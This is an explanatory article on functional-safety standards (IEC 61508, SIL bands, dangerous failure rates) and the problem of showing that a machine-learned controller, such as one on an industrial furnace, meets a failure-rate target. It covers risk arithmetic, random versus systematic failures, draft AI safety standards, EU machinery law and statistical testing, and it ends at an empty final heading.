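# Dangerous failure rates of machine-learned controllers and safety-integrity targets

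## Safety-integrity targets and dangerous failures per hour

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and released the current edition in 2010. Standards for particular industries build on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery. Under all of these standards, an engineer first decides how often a given accident may happen, then works out how often the system that prevents it may fail. That allowed failure rate is the safety-integrity target, which for a system that works continuously is a number of dangerous failures per hour.

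These standards were developed with relays, valves and hand-written programs in mind. The target means the same thing for a controller that learned its behaviour from data, but several of the usual ways of showing that a system meets it are unavailable.

### A furnace with a controller and a trip system

*ČSN EN ISO 13577-4* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2023), the Czech edition of the international standard on protective systems for industrial furnaces, describes a heat-treating furnace that runs at 500 °C and has 40 burners, 20 along each side. Two blowers supply the combustion air, two valves regulate the fuel, and a central control system adjusts both to hold the temperature. Suppose the owner replaces the program in that control system with a learned controller, such as a neural network fitted to years of furnace records, to set the valves and blowers from sensor readings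 and use less gas.

IEC 61508 calls the furnace the equipment under control, meaning the machine or plant that the controller runs and that can cause harm. Holding the temperature is a control function. Most mistakes the controller can make only cost money. If it lets the temperature fall too low, a batch of steel comes out soft, and if it closes the fuel valves for no reason, production stops. A dangerous failure is one that can lead to a hazardous situation. For example, the controller might cut the air while gas keeps flowing, so that unburnt gas collects in the chamber, or it might heat the furnace beyond what its structure can withstand.

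For such cases the furnace has a separate trip system, with its own temperature and air-pressure sensors, that shuts off the fuel only when a reading crosses a fixed limit. This is a protection function, and an event that requires it to act is called a demand. A dangerous controller failure, a sticking valve or a broken blower creates a demand. The furnace standard requires the trip sensors to be independent of process control and the safe state to be power-off. It also requires every safety function to be tested at least once a year, unless the designer has followed the full functional-safety standards and can justify a longer interval.

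The controller and the trip system need different measures of reliability. The controller acts all the time, and a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. This is continuous mode, and the IEC guidance reprinted in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives furnace burner control as an example. The measure is the dangerous failure rate, which is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. It is abbreviated PFH, from the older name "probability of a dangerous failure per hour". The trip system may sit idle for years, and a fault in it harms nobody until a demand arrives. Its measure is the probability of failure on demand, or PFD.

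### The four levels and the line at 10⁻⁵

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands of required PFH or PFD, with SIL 4 the strictest. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a protection function has a PFD target if it has to act less than once a year (low-demand mode), and a PFH target if it has to act at least once a year (high-demand mode) or operates in continuous mode. Machine builders often use another standard, ISO 13849, which has performance levels (PL) from a, the least reliable, to e, the most reliable. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) compares the two scales.

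| PFH, continuous or high demand | Average interval for one unit that never stops | SIL | PL in ISO 13849 | PFD, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11.4 years | none | a | – |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11.4 to 114 years | 1 | b down to 3 × 10⁻⁶, c below it | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 | d | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 | e | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
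| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 4 | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The PFH and PFD columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A trip system with a PFD of 0.1 that faces one demand a year fails to stop one hazard every ten years on average, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the two scales agree at the boundary between low-demand and high-demand modes. SIL 4 is rare. Some industries exclude it because they consider such reliable systems unrealistic to build and operate, although railway signalling relies on it.

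A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. A "SIL 2 controller" means a controller suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, and failures of the sensors and valves count toward the same limit on dangerous failures.

The top of the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁵ per hour, separates ordinary control systems from those that count as safety-related. It amounts to an average of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years of continuous furnace operation. At a constant rate, a single unit has about an 8% chance of failing dangerously in any given year, and a better than one-in-three chance of running 11.4 years without a dangerous failure. The owner of one furnace may therefore never see such a failure, but a manufacturer with 1,000 of these controllers in the field should expect one every 100 hours, or roughly every four days.

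### From a tolerable accident rate to a target

IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) sets out the reasoning behind a target step by step. The engineer picks a hazard, describes how an accident would unfold and how badly it would hurt people, and takes a tolerable rate for harm of that severity. The engineer then estimates how often something starts that sequence of events, how likely it is that anyone is in the danger zone, and how likely that person is to escape unharmed. These estimates give the expected accident rate without the safety function. Comparing that rate with the tolerable rate gives the failure rate allowed for the function.

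For the furnace, with numbers invented for the purpose, the sum goes like this. The owner will tolerate a fatal explosion no more than once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ per year. (Offshore oil and gas companies often apply the same figure to the loss of a platform's main safety functions, such as its escape ways.) Somebody is near the furnace a tenth of the time, and an explosion would kill a person standing there in half of all cases. One explosion in twenty is then fatal, so the furnace may explode twenty times as often as the limit for deaths:

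10⁻⁴ ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻³ per year, or once in 500 years.

Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This would be the controller's target if the furnace had no trip system and every dangerous controller failure led to an explosion. It lies in the SIL 2 band.

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, another reprint of IEC guidance, gives the hazard rate of a trip system in low-demand mode as the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. If the trip system has a PFD of 0.02, which is SIL 1, demands may arrive at a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ ÷ 0.02 = 0.1 per year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Adding the trip system therefore relaxes the controller's target by a factor of fifty, from the middle of SIL 2 to just outside SIL 1.

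Valves and blowers also cause demands, so the controller is allowed only part of the 0.1 per year. The multiplication also assumes that the controller and the trip system fail independently. If one blocked air line gives both of them a false reading, it creates a demand and disables the trip system at the same time, and explosions will be more frequent than calculated.

Designers can choose how to divide the required risk reduction among several systems. In one of Lundteigen's examples, overpressure in a tank occurs once in five years and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years, so the rate must be reduced by a factor of 2,000. A single SIL 3 function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ can achieve this, as can a function with a PFD of 10⁻² combined with an independent safeguard that fails one time in twenty.

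Many engineers read the target off a scoring table instead of calculating it, and the tables do not always agree. The furnace standard in Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh applies two methods to over-temperature in three settings, ordered from lower to higher risk. The machinery standard's method gives SIL 2, SIL 2 and SIL 3, while the process-industry standard's method gives SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 2. The comparison is loose because the assumptions about who is nearby differ somewhat between the two sets of examples. Still, one level is a factor of ten in the failure rate, and judgement can easily change a target by that much before anyone has tested a controller against it.

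### Random and systematic failures

If the contacts of a relay in the trip system weld together after nine years of service, the failure is random. It is caused by physical degradation, and although nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, a large population of relays fails at a stable rate. A systematic failure results from a fault in the design, the specification or the data. The fault can stay hidden for years, but it causes a failure in every unit built to the same design whenever its trigger occurs.

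Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures from component data. In a chain without redundancy, they add the component rates. With illustrative values of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for a sensor, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the logic unit and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve, the function has a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and falls in the SIL 1 band. More complex formulas account for self-tests and second channels. Those in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH, use the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel, the share of failures that diagnostics detect, the share that affects both channels at once, and the length of service. They assume constant failure rates and do not cover software requirements.

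Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Carrone's *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) recounts a well-known case, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The software of the unit that measured the rocket's attitude tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The rocket then veered off its path and broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The backup would very probably have saved the rocket if the first unit had failed randomly, but this was a common-cause failure, in which both units contained the same fault and received the same trigger.

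Such faults are common enough to have shaped the standards. In the 1970s designers concentrated on random hardware failures. According to IEC (2022), the idea of the SIL arose because systematic failures were becoming more important in complex systems. IEC cites a study by the British safety regulator, HSE, of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so nearly two thirds of the failures originated before the system entered service. The sample is small and contains only systems that failed, so it gives no failure rate, but it suggests that a PFH calculated from component data alone can miss the causes of most failures.

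IEC 61508 deals with this by grading the development process. For each SIL it lists techniques and how strongly it recommends them. For example, it makes no recommendation on automated checking for error-prone uses of a programming language at SIL 1 and SIL 2, but strongly recommends it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Systematic capability is the confidence that a development process has kept systematic faults low enough for a given SIL. According to Carrone, nobody can show that a software-based system has met the continuous-mode rates, so for software the rates only set how rigorous development must be, and the choice of techniques for each level rests on value judgements. Good development raises confidence in the program, but it does not measure how often the program fails. When a manufacturer declares a hand-written program fit for SIL 2, the PFH band for that level is therefore an expected failure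 rate, not an observed one.

### What a failure rate depends on

A program with a systematic fault fails every time the trigger occurs. Because the triggers arrive irregularly, the failures do too, so they can be described by a rate. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that a controller meets in use. For a given profile, the dangerous failure rate is the number of times each kind of situation arises per hour multiplied by the chance that the controller fails dangerously in it, summed over all kinds of situation.

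The furnace controller might always mishandle an operator opening the door while one blower is down for repair. If this happens every two years at a plant, the fault alone contributes 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, too many for any SIL. For the identical controller at a plant where it happens once in fifty years, the contribution is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, within the SIL 1 band. Ariane 5 had the same problem on a larger scale because its software came from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without a stated operational profile, and a record from one plant applies to another only as far as their profiles match.

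Confidence in a claimed rate is separate from the rate itself, which depends on the controller and its profile. Confidence depends on the evidence collected, so it can be low even for an excellent controller. A thousand hours without a dangerous failure are weak support for a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, because a controller with a rate ten times higher would also run that long without one about nine times in ten.

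One of IEC 61508's routes for hardware lets designers use less redundancy if they have good field data, but they must then account for uncertainty in the calculation, for instance by showing with 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) stays below its limit. Scarce data raise the calculated PFD even if the device is reliable. The standards do not settle how much field experience is enough. exida, a certification company that Lundteigen cites, suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. It would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years to accumulate that many hours, and a hardware or software upgrade in the meantime can invalidate the record.

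### What is different about a learned controller

A learned controller has systematic faults like any other software, but engineers lack much of what they normally use to find and limit them. Nobody has written a complete specification of its behaviour; as Lundteigen points out, the training data specify it implicitly, and more vaguely than a document would. Reviewers cannot read its logic as they would read a program, because the mapping from sensor readings to valve settings is stored in many fitted numbers. Its behaviour also depends on its training data. If the furnace records contain few cold starts, the controller will still produce a valve setting during a cold start, but no engineer chose that setting, and slightly different records might have changed it. Retraining the controller on another year of data can alter its response to situations it used to handle well, even though nobody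 has edited the code.

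## What the standards let a learned controller claim

Under IEC 61508, the furnace owner can treat the learned controller as an ordinary control system and leave safety to the trip system, but then may not claim a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour. The owner can claim a lower rate if the controller performs a safety function itself, but it then needs a SIL, and the owner must justify the claim with development methods that mostly do not fit learned software.

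### Keeping the controller outside the safety system

Clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1 applies when dangerous failures of a control system create demands on a safety system, but the designer does not want to designate the control system as safety-related. For this case, the IEC guidance reprinted in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* says the designer must allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, adequately demonstrate that the control system achieves that rate, determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system.

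The limit on the rate applies however good the controller is. With a trip system that has a PFD of 0.02, the furnace can tolerate 0.1 demands per year from all causes. A controller with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour accounts for 0.088 demands per year, which leaves the valves and blowers a combined allowance of one demand in about 80 years. No owner could count on that, so the trip system has to improve. With a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2, the furnace can tolerate 0.4 demands per year. The owner can then allow the controller 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 5.7 years, and keep more than half of the tolerable demands for other causes.

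IEC 61511 sets the same limit for process plants, where the ordinary controller is called the basic process control system. Unless its builder followed the functional-safety standard, an engineer may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. If it also serves as a layer of protection, the engineer may credit it with reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten.

The clause requires evidence even for a modest rate. It accepts operating experience with the control system in a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database on generic equipment. Databases hold failure rates for processors and output cards, and a conventional reliability analysis combines those rates. Neither covers the case in which working hardware takes correct sensor readings and computes a bad valve setting. Operating experience does cover it,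 but the years that the furnace ran on its old hand-written program are not evidence about the learned controller that replaced it.

The standard also gives the developer little help in reaching such a rate. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, reports an observation by the software engineer Martyn Thomas that a safety function that may fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours is too unreliable for any SIL, so the standard recommends no techniques for developing it. Thomas was discussing safety functions, but the owner of a controller outside the safety system must also demonstrate a failure rate without a list of recommended methods for achieving it.

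### Why the failure modes are the hard condition

Engineers use the list of failure modes to specify the trip system, providing a sensor and a limit for each way the controller can endanger the furnace. If the list omits a failure mode, the trip system may be unable to detect it, and then its PFD is irrelevant. A low demand rate does not help, because the calculation assumes that the trip system can respond to every demand it counts.

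Suppose the old program always moved the two fuel valves together. An engineer could quickly list its dangerous outputs: too much fuel, too little air, a frozen setting, an oscillation. The learned controller sets each valve separately and has learned to hold the average temperature at 500 °C. In some rare state it might overheat one side of the chamber and underheat the other. The average would stay at 500 °C, and a trip system with its temperature sensor on the cooler side would not act. The engineers who placed that sensor had no reason to consider this failure, because the old program could not produce it.

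Some failures are dangerous because people have to step in to fix them. *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, 2021) describes a laser cutter that lifts finished parts out of sheet metal with 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. When a part sticks, the machine tries to free it using strategies that machine learning has optimised. Failed attempts affect safety as well as production, because somebody has to go inside the guards to clear the jam, and each visit is a demand on the guards. Mattiuzzo and colleagues, who work for the German occupational safety bodies KAN and BAuA, therefore require the risk assessment to include a demand rate that the learned strategy must not exceed.

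Brazendale (1995) described the failure modes of even ordinary computer-based systems as complex, very large in number and not always predictable, and the clause demands only the *reasonably foreseeable* ones. But a reviewer can look for failure modes in hand-written code but not in a neural network, so "foreseeable" loses much of its meaning if it refers to the causes of failure.

It keeps its meaning for effects. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that hazard analysis already treats any control system as a black box. For the furnace, an engineer could assume that the controller may command any combination of valve and blower settings, in any order, and design the trip system to handle them all. That is probably the most defensible way to meet the third condition. It requires more sensors and causes more needless shutdowns, because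 the trip system must guard against combinations that a competent controller would never command. It also doesn't establish how often each combination will occur.

Independence, the fourth condition, depends mostly on wiring and sensors, as it does for any controller. But if engineers chose the trip limits from the same furnace records used to train the controller, readings from a badly calibrated thermometer could make both wrong.

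### Giving the controller a SIL

Sometimes the learned part cannot stay outside the safety function. Mattiuzzo and colleagues compare two driverless transport vehicles that both use machine learning to improve their navigation in an area that people can enter. The first vehicle avoids collisions with protective sensors and a conventionally programmed speed control, and they accept it under certain conditions. In the second, machine learning also adjusts the speed, which brings it inside the safety function, and it uses a method that nobody can interpret and that keeps learning in service. They found this design incompatible with the European machinery law of the time, because no proven method could assess its risk.

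The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, contains almost nothing on learned controllers. Its table of software design techniques lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. This rating strongly discourages the technique but allows it if the designer justifies the choice to the assessor. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry as covering only a system that uses AI to repair or work around its own faults, which would make its reaction to a fault unpredictable. In their view, the entry does not rule out a controller that is learned from the start. Even on that reading, the edition contains no method for showing that such a controller meets its SIL.

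Two committees have been working to fill the gap. The first result was ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions, so it is relevant to both of the owner's options. It is guidance, and nobody can certify a product against it.

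TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far existing functional-safety standards can deal with it. The class depends more on how well people understand the model than on whether it is labeled "AI". If a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the outputs, the model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and its developers can show that it is compatible with the standards. A furnace controller that fits a few coefficients in a heat-balance equation might qualify. Developers often use a neural network because the physics is too complex for a scientific model, and compatibility is then hard to demonstrate.

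Some learned safety functions can meet the standards with existing methods. In one example, an aluminium die-casting plant uses a decision tree that looks for faults in sensors, network and hardware and stops the plant when it finds one. Engineers can read the tree, and it does not change after training. Mattiuzzo and colleagues, who describe the example, consider ordinary software quality methods sufficient for it, although they warn that a very complex tree can be as hard to evaluate as a neural network.

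When existing standards do not suffice, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring the data, learning from them, and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer selects properties that matter for safety, then finds methods and acceptance criteria for them. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) gives the example of an image-recognition network whose performance is measured per pixel, per image, per sequence and per dataset. None of these measures is a rate per hour, so a developer who meets the criteria for all of them still has to relate them to the PFH.

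### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the classes under the name "software technology classes", but the 2025 drafts of its parts differed in how they treated them. Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), contains the general requirements. Part 3, which IEC (2025) circulated for the same vote, covers software.

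| Class | Meaning | Draft Part 1 | Draft Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional-safety standards are enough | applies | applies |
| II | Existing standards fall short, but known additional methods can make up the difference | applies, with the added requirements of TS 22440 | applies |
| III | No known set of methods is enough | not included | applies |

The draft of Part 1 seems more sensible, since a standard can hardly set requirements for technology that, by definition, no known methods can make acceptable. A note in the draft allows SILs for hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a processor correctly rated as suitable for SIL 2 functions with a class III network running on it, although the rating would not cover the network.

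Neither draft contains techniques for machine learning. Part 3 only refers to outside guidance, which leaves the actual requirements for class II to the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 of that series sets requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, and developers are to use it together with the functional-safety standard for their field. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, on 11 April 2026.

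Voting on the final draft of IEC 61508 Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. For now, a manufacturer who wants a SIL for a neural network has to agree on the methods with an assessor case by case.

According to the introduction to the draft of Part 1, engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but they can claim the SIL's target failure rate for a safety function if they have met all the requirements. For hand-written software, those requirements include the graded lists of techniques. For a class II controller, they would also include TS 22440, so nobody can show that they have met them all until TS 22440 is final.

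Ladkin doubts that using prescribed development techniques justifies claiming a failure rate, even for ordinary software. Careful development probably produces better programs, but he knew of no study that linked a particular technique to a particular failure rate, let alone to power-of-ten bands. If he is right, a complete TS 22440 would permit failure-rate claims for learned controllers, as for hand-written ones, without a measured rate to support them.

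### European machinery law

A machine sold in the European Union also has to satisfy the law. When Mattiuzzo and colleagues wrote, the Machinery Directive of 2006 was in force and the European Commission had just proposed a replacement. They named four things that would make their second vehicle acceptable:

- a recognised method for developing the learned speed control, for example in a harmonised standard
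- a way to check the reliability of the algorithm
- a safety function that reaches its required SIL or performance level with the learned part included
- a check after every optimisation step that the function stays within the limits in the risk assessment

The replacement, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, became law in 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may usually assess their own machines, but they must bring in an independent notified body for safety components and embedded systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This holds even if they have followed a harmonised standard. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine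 is learning. Data on the system's safety-related decisions must be kept for a year.

The special procedure does not apply to the furnace controller as long as the trip system performs the safety functions. If a controller does perform a safety function, "self-evolving" clearly covers a network that keeps learning in service. The term fits a network that was trained once and then frozen much less well, and its manufacturer would be unwise to rely on either reading without asking a notified body. The regulation sets no failure rate for learned functions. The numerical targets come from the standards, so the question of how to count a learned error remains.

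### Are learned errors random or systematic?

Whether a network's errors are classed as random or systematic determines what its developer has to show, because only random failures enter the PFH calculation. The earlier example of a sensor, logic unit and valve had a hardware PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Adding a network whose errors are systematic leaves the calculated PFH unchanged, well within the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵. If the errors are random, the developer has to show that the network adds fewer than 8 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour, or about one in 14 years.

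Braband and Schäbe favour the second treatment. They regard machine learning as large-scale statistical curve fitting. A fitted curve misses some points, and its parameters depend on the sample used, so the system has a probability of error even if its programmers made no mistake. They would therefore give the learned part a share of the budget for random failures.

Their worked example sorts objects into two groups by a single measured number. Applied to the furnace, it could be a flame detector that reads the brightness at a burner and reports a flame when the reading is above a threshold *z*. The dangerous error is to report a flame at a burner that has gone out. If the readings from dark burners follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the probability of that error is

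α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since *m* and σ come from a training sample, the method replaces each with a pessimistic bound that has a probability γ of being wrong, and counts α + 2γ as the error probability. A SIL 1 protection function may have a PFD of up to 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

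If *m* and σ were known exactly, the threshold would have to lie 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for dark burners. With 100 training readings, the pessimistic bounds raise it to about 2.6, so the detector will more often mistake a weak flame for none and stop the furnace needlessly. At SIL 4, where the PFD limit is 10⁻⁴, the same split requires about 4.1 standard deviations with known parameters and 6.1 with 100 readings. A hundred readings cannot show that brightness still follows a normal distribution six standard deviations from the mean. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known, an assumption that a developer of a real system would have to justify.

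They close with a seemingly easy challenge. A developer is given a set of points in a plane, sorted into two classes by an unknown rule, and may ask for more points, up to a limit. Under what assumptions, checkable in practice, could the developer defend a SIL for a classifier trained on those points? If nobody can answer that, they argue, at least some kinds of machine learning have no place in safety functions. For now, they think a developer can avoid a full assessment if either the AI has no critical consequences or a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL checks its decisions and blocks the dangerous ones. The second option resembles the furnace and its trip system.

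Mattiuzzo and colleagues also reject the old division, in which only hardware fails randomly and all software failures are systematic, as untenable for most machine-learning methods. They argue mainly that an algorithm may continue to learn in service and arrive at a strategy its developers never intended. This is a good argument about controllers that keep learning, because two that were identical when they left the factory will come to behave differently at different plants, so a fault in one need not exist in the other. The argument is weak for a frozen network. Mattiuzzo and colleagues say only that static strategies can also be hard to assess, and they allow their own frozen decision tree to go through the normal software process.

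The argument that a frozen network's errors are systematic rests on the definition in IEC 61508, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate it. A frozen network that computes a wrong valve setting from one set of readings will do so every time it receives them, in every furnace that has a copy. Replacing the processor does not help, but retraining may, because it changes the design. TR 5469 follows this view in practice by extending the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI.

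One way to reconcile the two views is to attribute the randomness to the furnace instead of the network. A network that always responds the same way to the same input still has a failure rate when the situations it handles arise irregularly, as with the furnace door and the broken blower. This justifies adding that rate to the hardware's failure rate in a single channel, provided the developer states the operational profile. But the same reasoning applies to hand-written software, so it doesn't justify treating learned errors as a new kind of failure. The practical difference is that programmers expect to remove each fault they find, whereas developers of a learned controller accept that some errors will remain, and retraining to remove one may introduce another.

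The reconciliation no longer holds once there is more than one copy. Two hardware channels that fail independently, each on one demand in 100, fail together on one in 10,000. Two copies of the same network with the same readings still fail together on one in 100, because a situation that makes one fail also makes the other fail. Separate sensors change the inputs slightly, which may prevent a joint failure, but only in borderline cases. Copies at different sites also fail together. If the gas supplier changes the composition of the gas, every furnace on that main may on the same day enter a state unfamiliar to its controller.

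Braband and Schäbe's sum, α + 2γ, has a similar dependence. The α describes chance at each demand, while the 2γ describes chance only once, when the developer collected the training sample. The average over all possible samples is correct, but a manufacturer sells detectors built from only one of them. With their SIL 1 numbers, up to one training sample in 40 would produce wrong bounds, and every detector built from that sample would have the same flaw for its whole service life.

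An assessor can therefore accept a rate for learned errors in the PFH sum while treating them as systematic everywhere else. In a redundancy calculation, learned errors count as common-cause failures between identical copies of the controller, and a fault found in one furnace is a reason to examine all the others.

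## How many failure-free hours a target requires

The most direct evidence for a dangerous failure rate comes from running the controller and counting its dangerous failures. This treats the controller as a black box, so it suits a neural network as well as a hand-written program. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a controller has to run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That would take 34 years on one furnace, or about four months on a hundred furnaces with the same controller.

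### The zero-failure bound

Let λ be the dangerous failure rate, and assume that it is constant, so that a failure is equally likely in any hour. The probability of failure-free operation for *T* hours is then

e^(−λ*T*).

With λ = 10⁻⁵ and *T* = 300,000 hours, this is 5%. A controller with a rate of 10⁻⁵ or worse would therefore complete 300,000 hours at most one time in twenty. An engineer who observes such a run can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵. For any other target or confidence *C*, the engineer sets e^(−λ*T*) equal to 1 − *C* and solves for the time:

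*T* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ.

The required number of failure-free hours is a numerator set by the confidence level, divided by the target failure rate per hour. The numerator is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 460,000 failure-free hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same two numerators.

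The required time is inversely proportional to the target, so the amount of testing the controller needs depends largely on the choice of trip system. Without a trip system, the furnace controller had a target of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would require 13 million failure-free hours. With the SIL 2 trip system, the owner could allow a target of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which requires 150,000 hours, or 17 years on one furnace.

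A controller that exactly meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour will fail the test 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller needs a true rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 28 times lower than the limit.

### What an observed failure costs

A dangerous failure during the test does not rule out a claim of 10⁻⁵, but it lengthens the test. If the engineer allows one failure, the test must be long enough that a controller at the limit would have no more than one failure only 5% of the time:

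e^(−λ*T*)(1 + λ*T*) = 0.05.

The solution is λ*T* = 4.74, or 474,000 hours. The same reasoning gives the hours for two failures.

| Failures allowed | Hours for 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% | Chance that a controller with a true rate of 10⁻⁶ passes at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 664,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 841,000 | 97% |

A manufacturer who trusts the controller may prefer the longer test, because the controller can still pass after one unlucky failure. But the manufacturer has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Extending the test after each failure until the total looks acceptable gives a bad controller several chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

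The table also assumes that nobody changes the controller after a failure. Most owners would change a controller that had let unburnt gas collect in a furnace, and once they retrain it, the hours logged before the failure are those of a different controller.

### Fleets and stricter targets

Hours from several units running the same controller can be added together, under conditions discussed below. The table gives the failure-free time needed to demonstrate each target at 95% confidence.

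| Target per hour | Total hours | One unit | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 years | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 years | 34 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 years | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 years | 3,420 years | 34 years |

A company with a hundred installations can, given some time, show that it meets a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A target of 10⁻⁹ can't be shown to be met before a product enters service, or for most products even afterwards. Such a strict target can still be reasonable. Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met this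 requirement would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached the same conclusion at NASA by a slightly different calculation. If a system is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years for the first failure. One failure is also too few to tell a good system, with a mean time of 10¹⁰ hours, from a bad one, with a mean time of 10⁹. A test with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one requires three failures, which would take 342 years.

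Their argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they call ultrareliability, although their title is often quoted against any attempt to measure software reliability. They class rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ as moderate, and 10⁻⁵ is in the middle of that range. They also thought testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies, because the fault-tolerant systems they had in mind were very expensive. Furnace controllers are already running at customers' plants, so collecting operating hours there costs little extra.

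Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper showed how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given claim at a given confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set a fixed limit beyond which nobody can validate software, such as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though readers have often credited the 1993 paper with one. They call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system, since a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code while an air traffic control system is a vast network. Their basic conclusion still stands, and some requirements have become even harder to validate. The protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain needed a PFD of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B twenty years before.

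### The odds of another failure-free period

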